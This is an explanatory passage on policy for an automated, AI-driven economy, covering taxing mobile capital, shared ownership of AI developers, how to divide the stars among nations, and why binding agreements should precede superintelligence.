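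Countries can pressure tax havens today. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States if they failed to report their American customers, and Trammell and Patel credit it with ending Swiss banking secrecy. Such threats work because havens are much smaller than the countries threatening them. In an automated economy, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow those countries and be able to ignore their threats. Trammell and Patel have a faint hope that AI will make it easier to monitor tax agreements and to commit to punishing anyone who breaks them.

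A country acting alone could base a company's obligations on where its customers are instead of where its machines are. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal in which companies contribute to a national capital fund according to their sales in that country. A company with 30% of its sales in Germany would owe Germany the same amount whether its robots were in Germany or in orbit. This would protect countries with many rich customers much better than poor countries. A purely American fund would pay nothing to people in Malawi, even if American companies owned all the robots there.

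Countries could also share ownership of the AI developers. Trammell and Patel mention a 2025 proposal by Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects of the United States and other countries into one or a few very large companies. Anyone could buy shares, and governments would regulate the companies as they regulate electricity and water suppliers. This could end the race between developers and let foreigners own part of the merged companies. But people without savings would still own no shares, and customers would have few alternatives if the regulators failed.

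### Dividing space

The rules for dividing up space could eventually matter more than any tax on Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the minimum energy needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. Ten billion probes would be about one for every galaxy that humanity could ever reach. A settled star system might be easy to defend, so the first division of the stars could be permanent.

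No way of dividing the stars is obviously fair. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations got an equal part of the Milky Way's 400 billion stars, each would have about two billion. That is about 200,000 stars for every resident of Tuvalu, but only 1.4 for every Indian. Equal shares per person would give everyone alive 50 stars, but would leave nothing for people born later unless they inherited some. An auction could give stars to the people who wanted them most, but it would favour the rich unless everyone had the same amount to bid.

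MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest postponing the choice. Countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle beyond the solar system for a time, or without wide approval, and use superintelligent advice to work out better rules. Clear law would also help within the solar system, because other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if seizing most of its resources plainly broke a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new space agreements by around 2027.

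The countries and companies with the best rockets would have to accept any such limit, although they have the most to gain from ignoring it. Anyone who broke it would also be very hard to stop. Nothing travels faster than light, so no one could catch a probe that had left years earlier at nearly that speed.

### Why timing matters

Countries may accept a fair division more readily before they know which of them will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise that, if it got there first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having everything. If output grew a hundredfold, 20% of it would be 20 times what the whole world produces now. The promise has to bind both sides in advance, because the winner would have little reason to agree to it afterward.

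The same is true within a country if ordinary people lose their bargaining power as machines replace them. In the earlier example, ruling by force cost the elite $30 billion a year, so people could demand up to that much and the elite would do better to pay. Once automation had cut the cost to $5 billion, the elite would refuse to pay more than that.

There are also reasons to introduce these policies in stages. Nobody knows how far AI will reduce wages, and a heavy tax on chips or robots today would discourage investment that might benefit workers. A one-time levy on existing wealth does less damage in theory, but only if investors believe the government won't repeat it. Korinek and Lockwood would start now with public funds, windfall clauses and better systems for taxing consumption, and leave taxes on AI systems' own capital until much later.

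An early agreement also has to last after people lose the power they used to get it. A ruler could cancel a yearly payment with a single order. Taking back shares that millions of people held in their own names would be harder, because courts, banks and foreign governments would have records of who owned them. A ruler could still take the shares if none of these institutions could prevent it.
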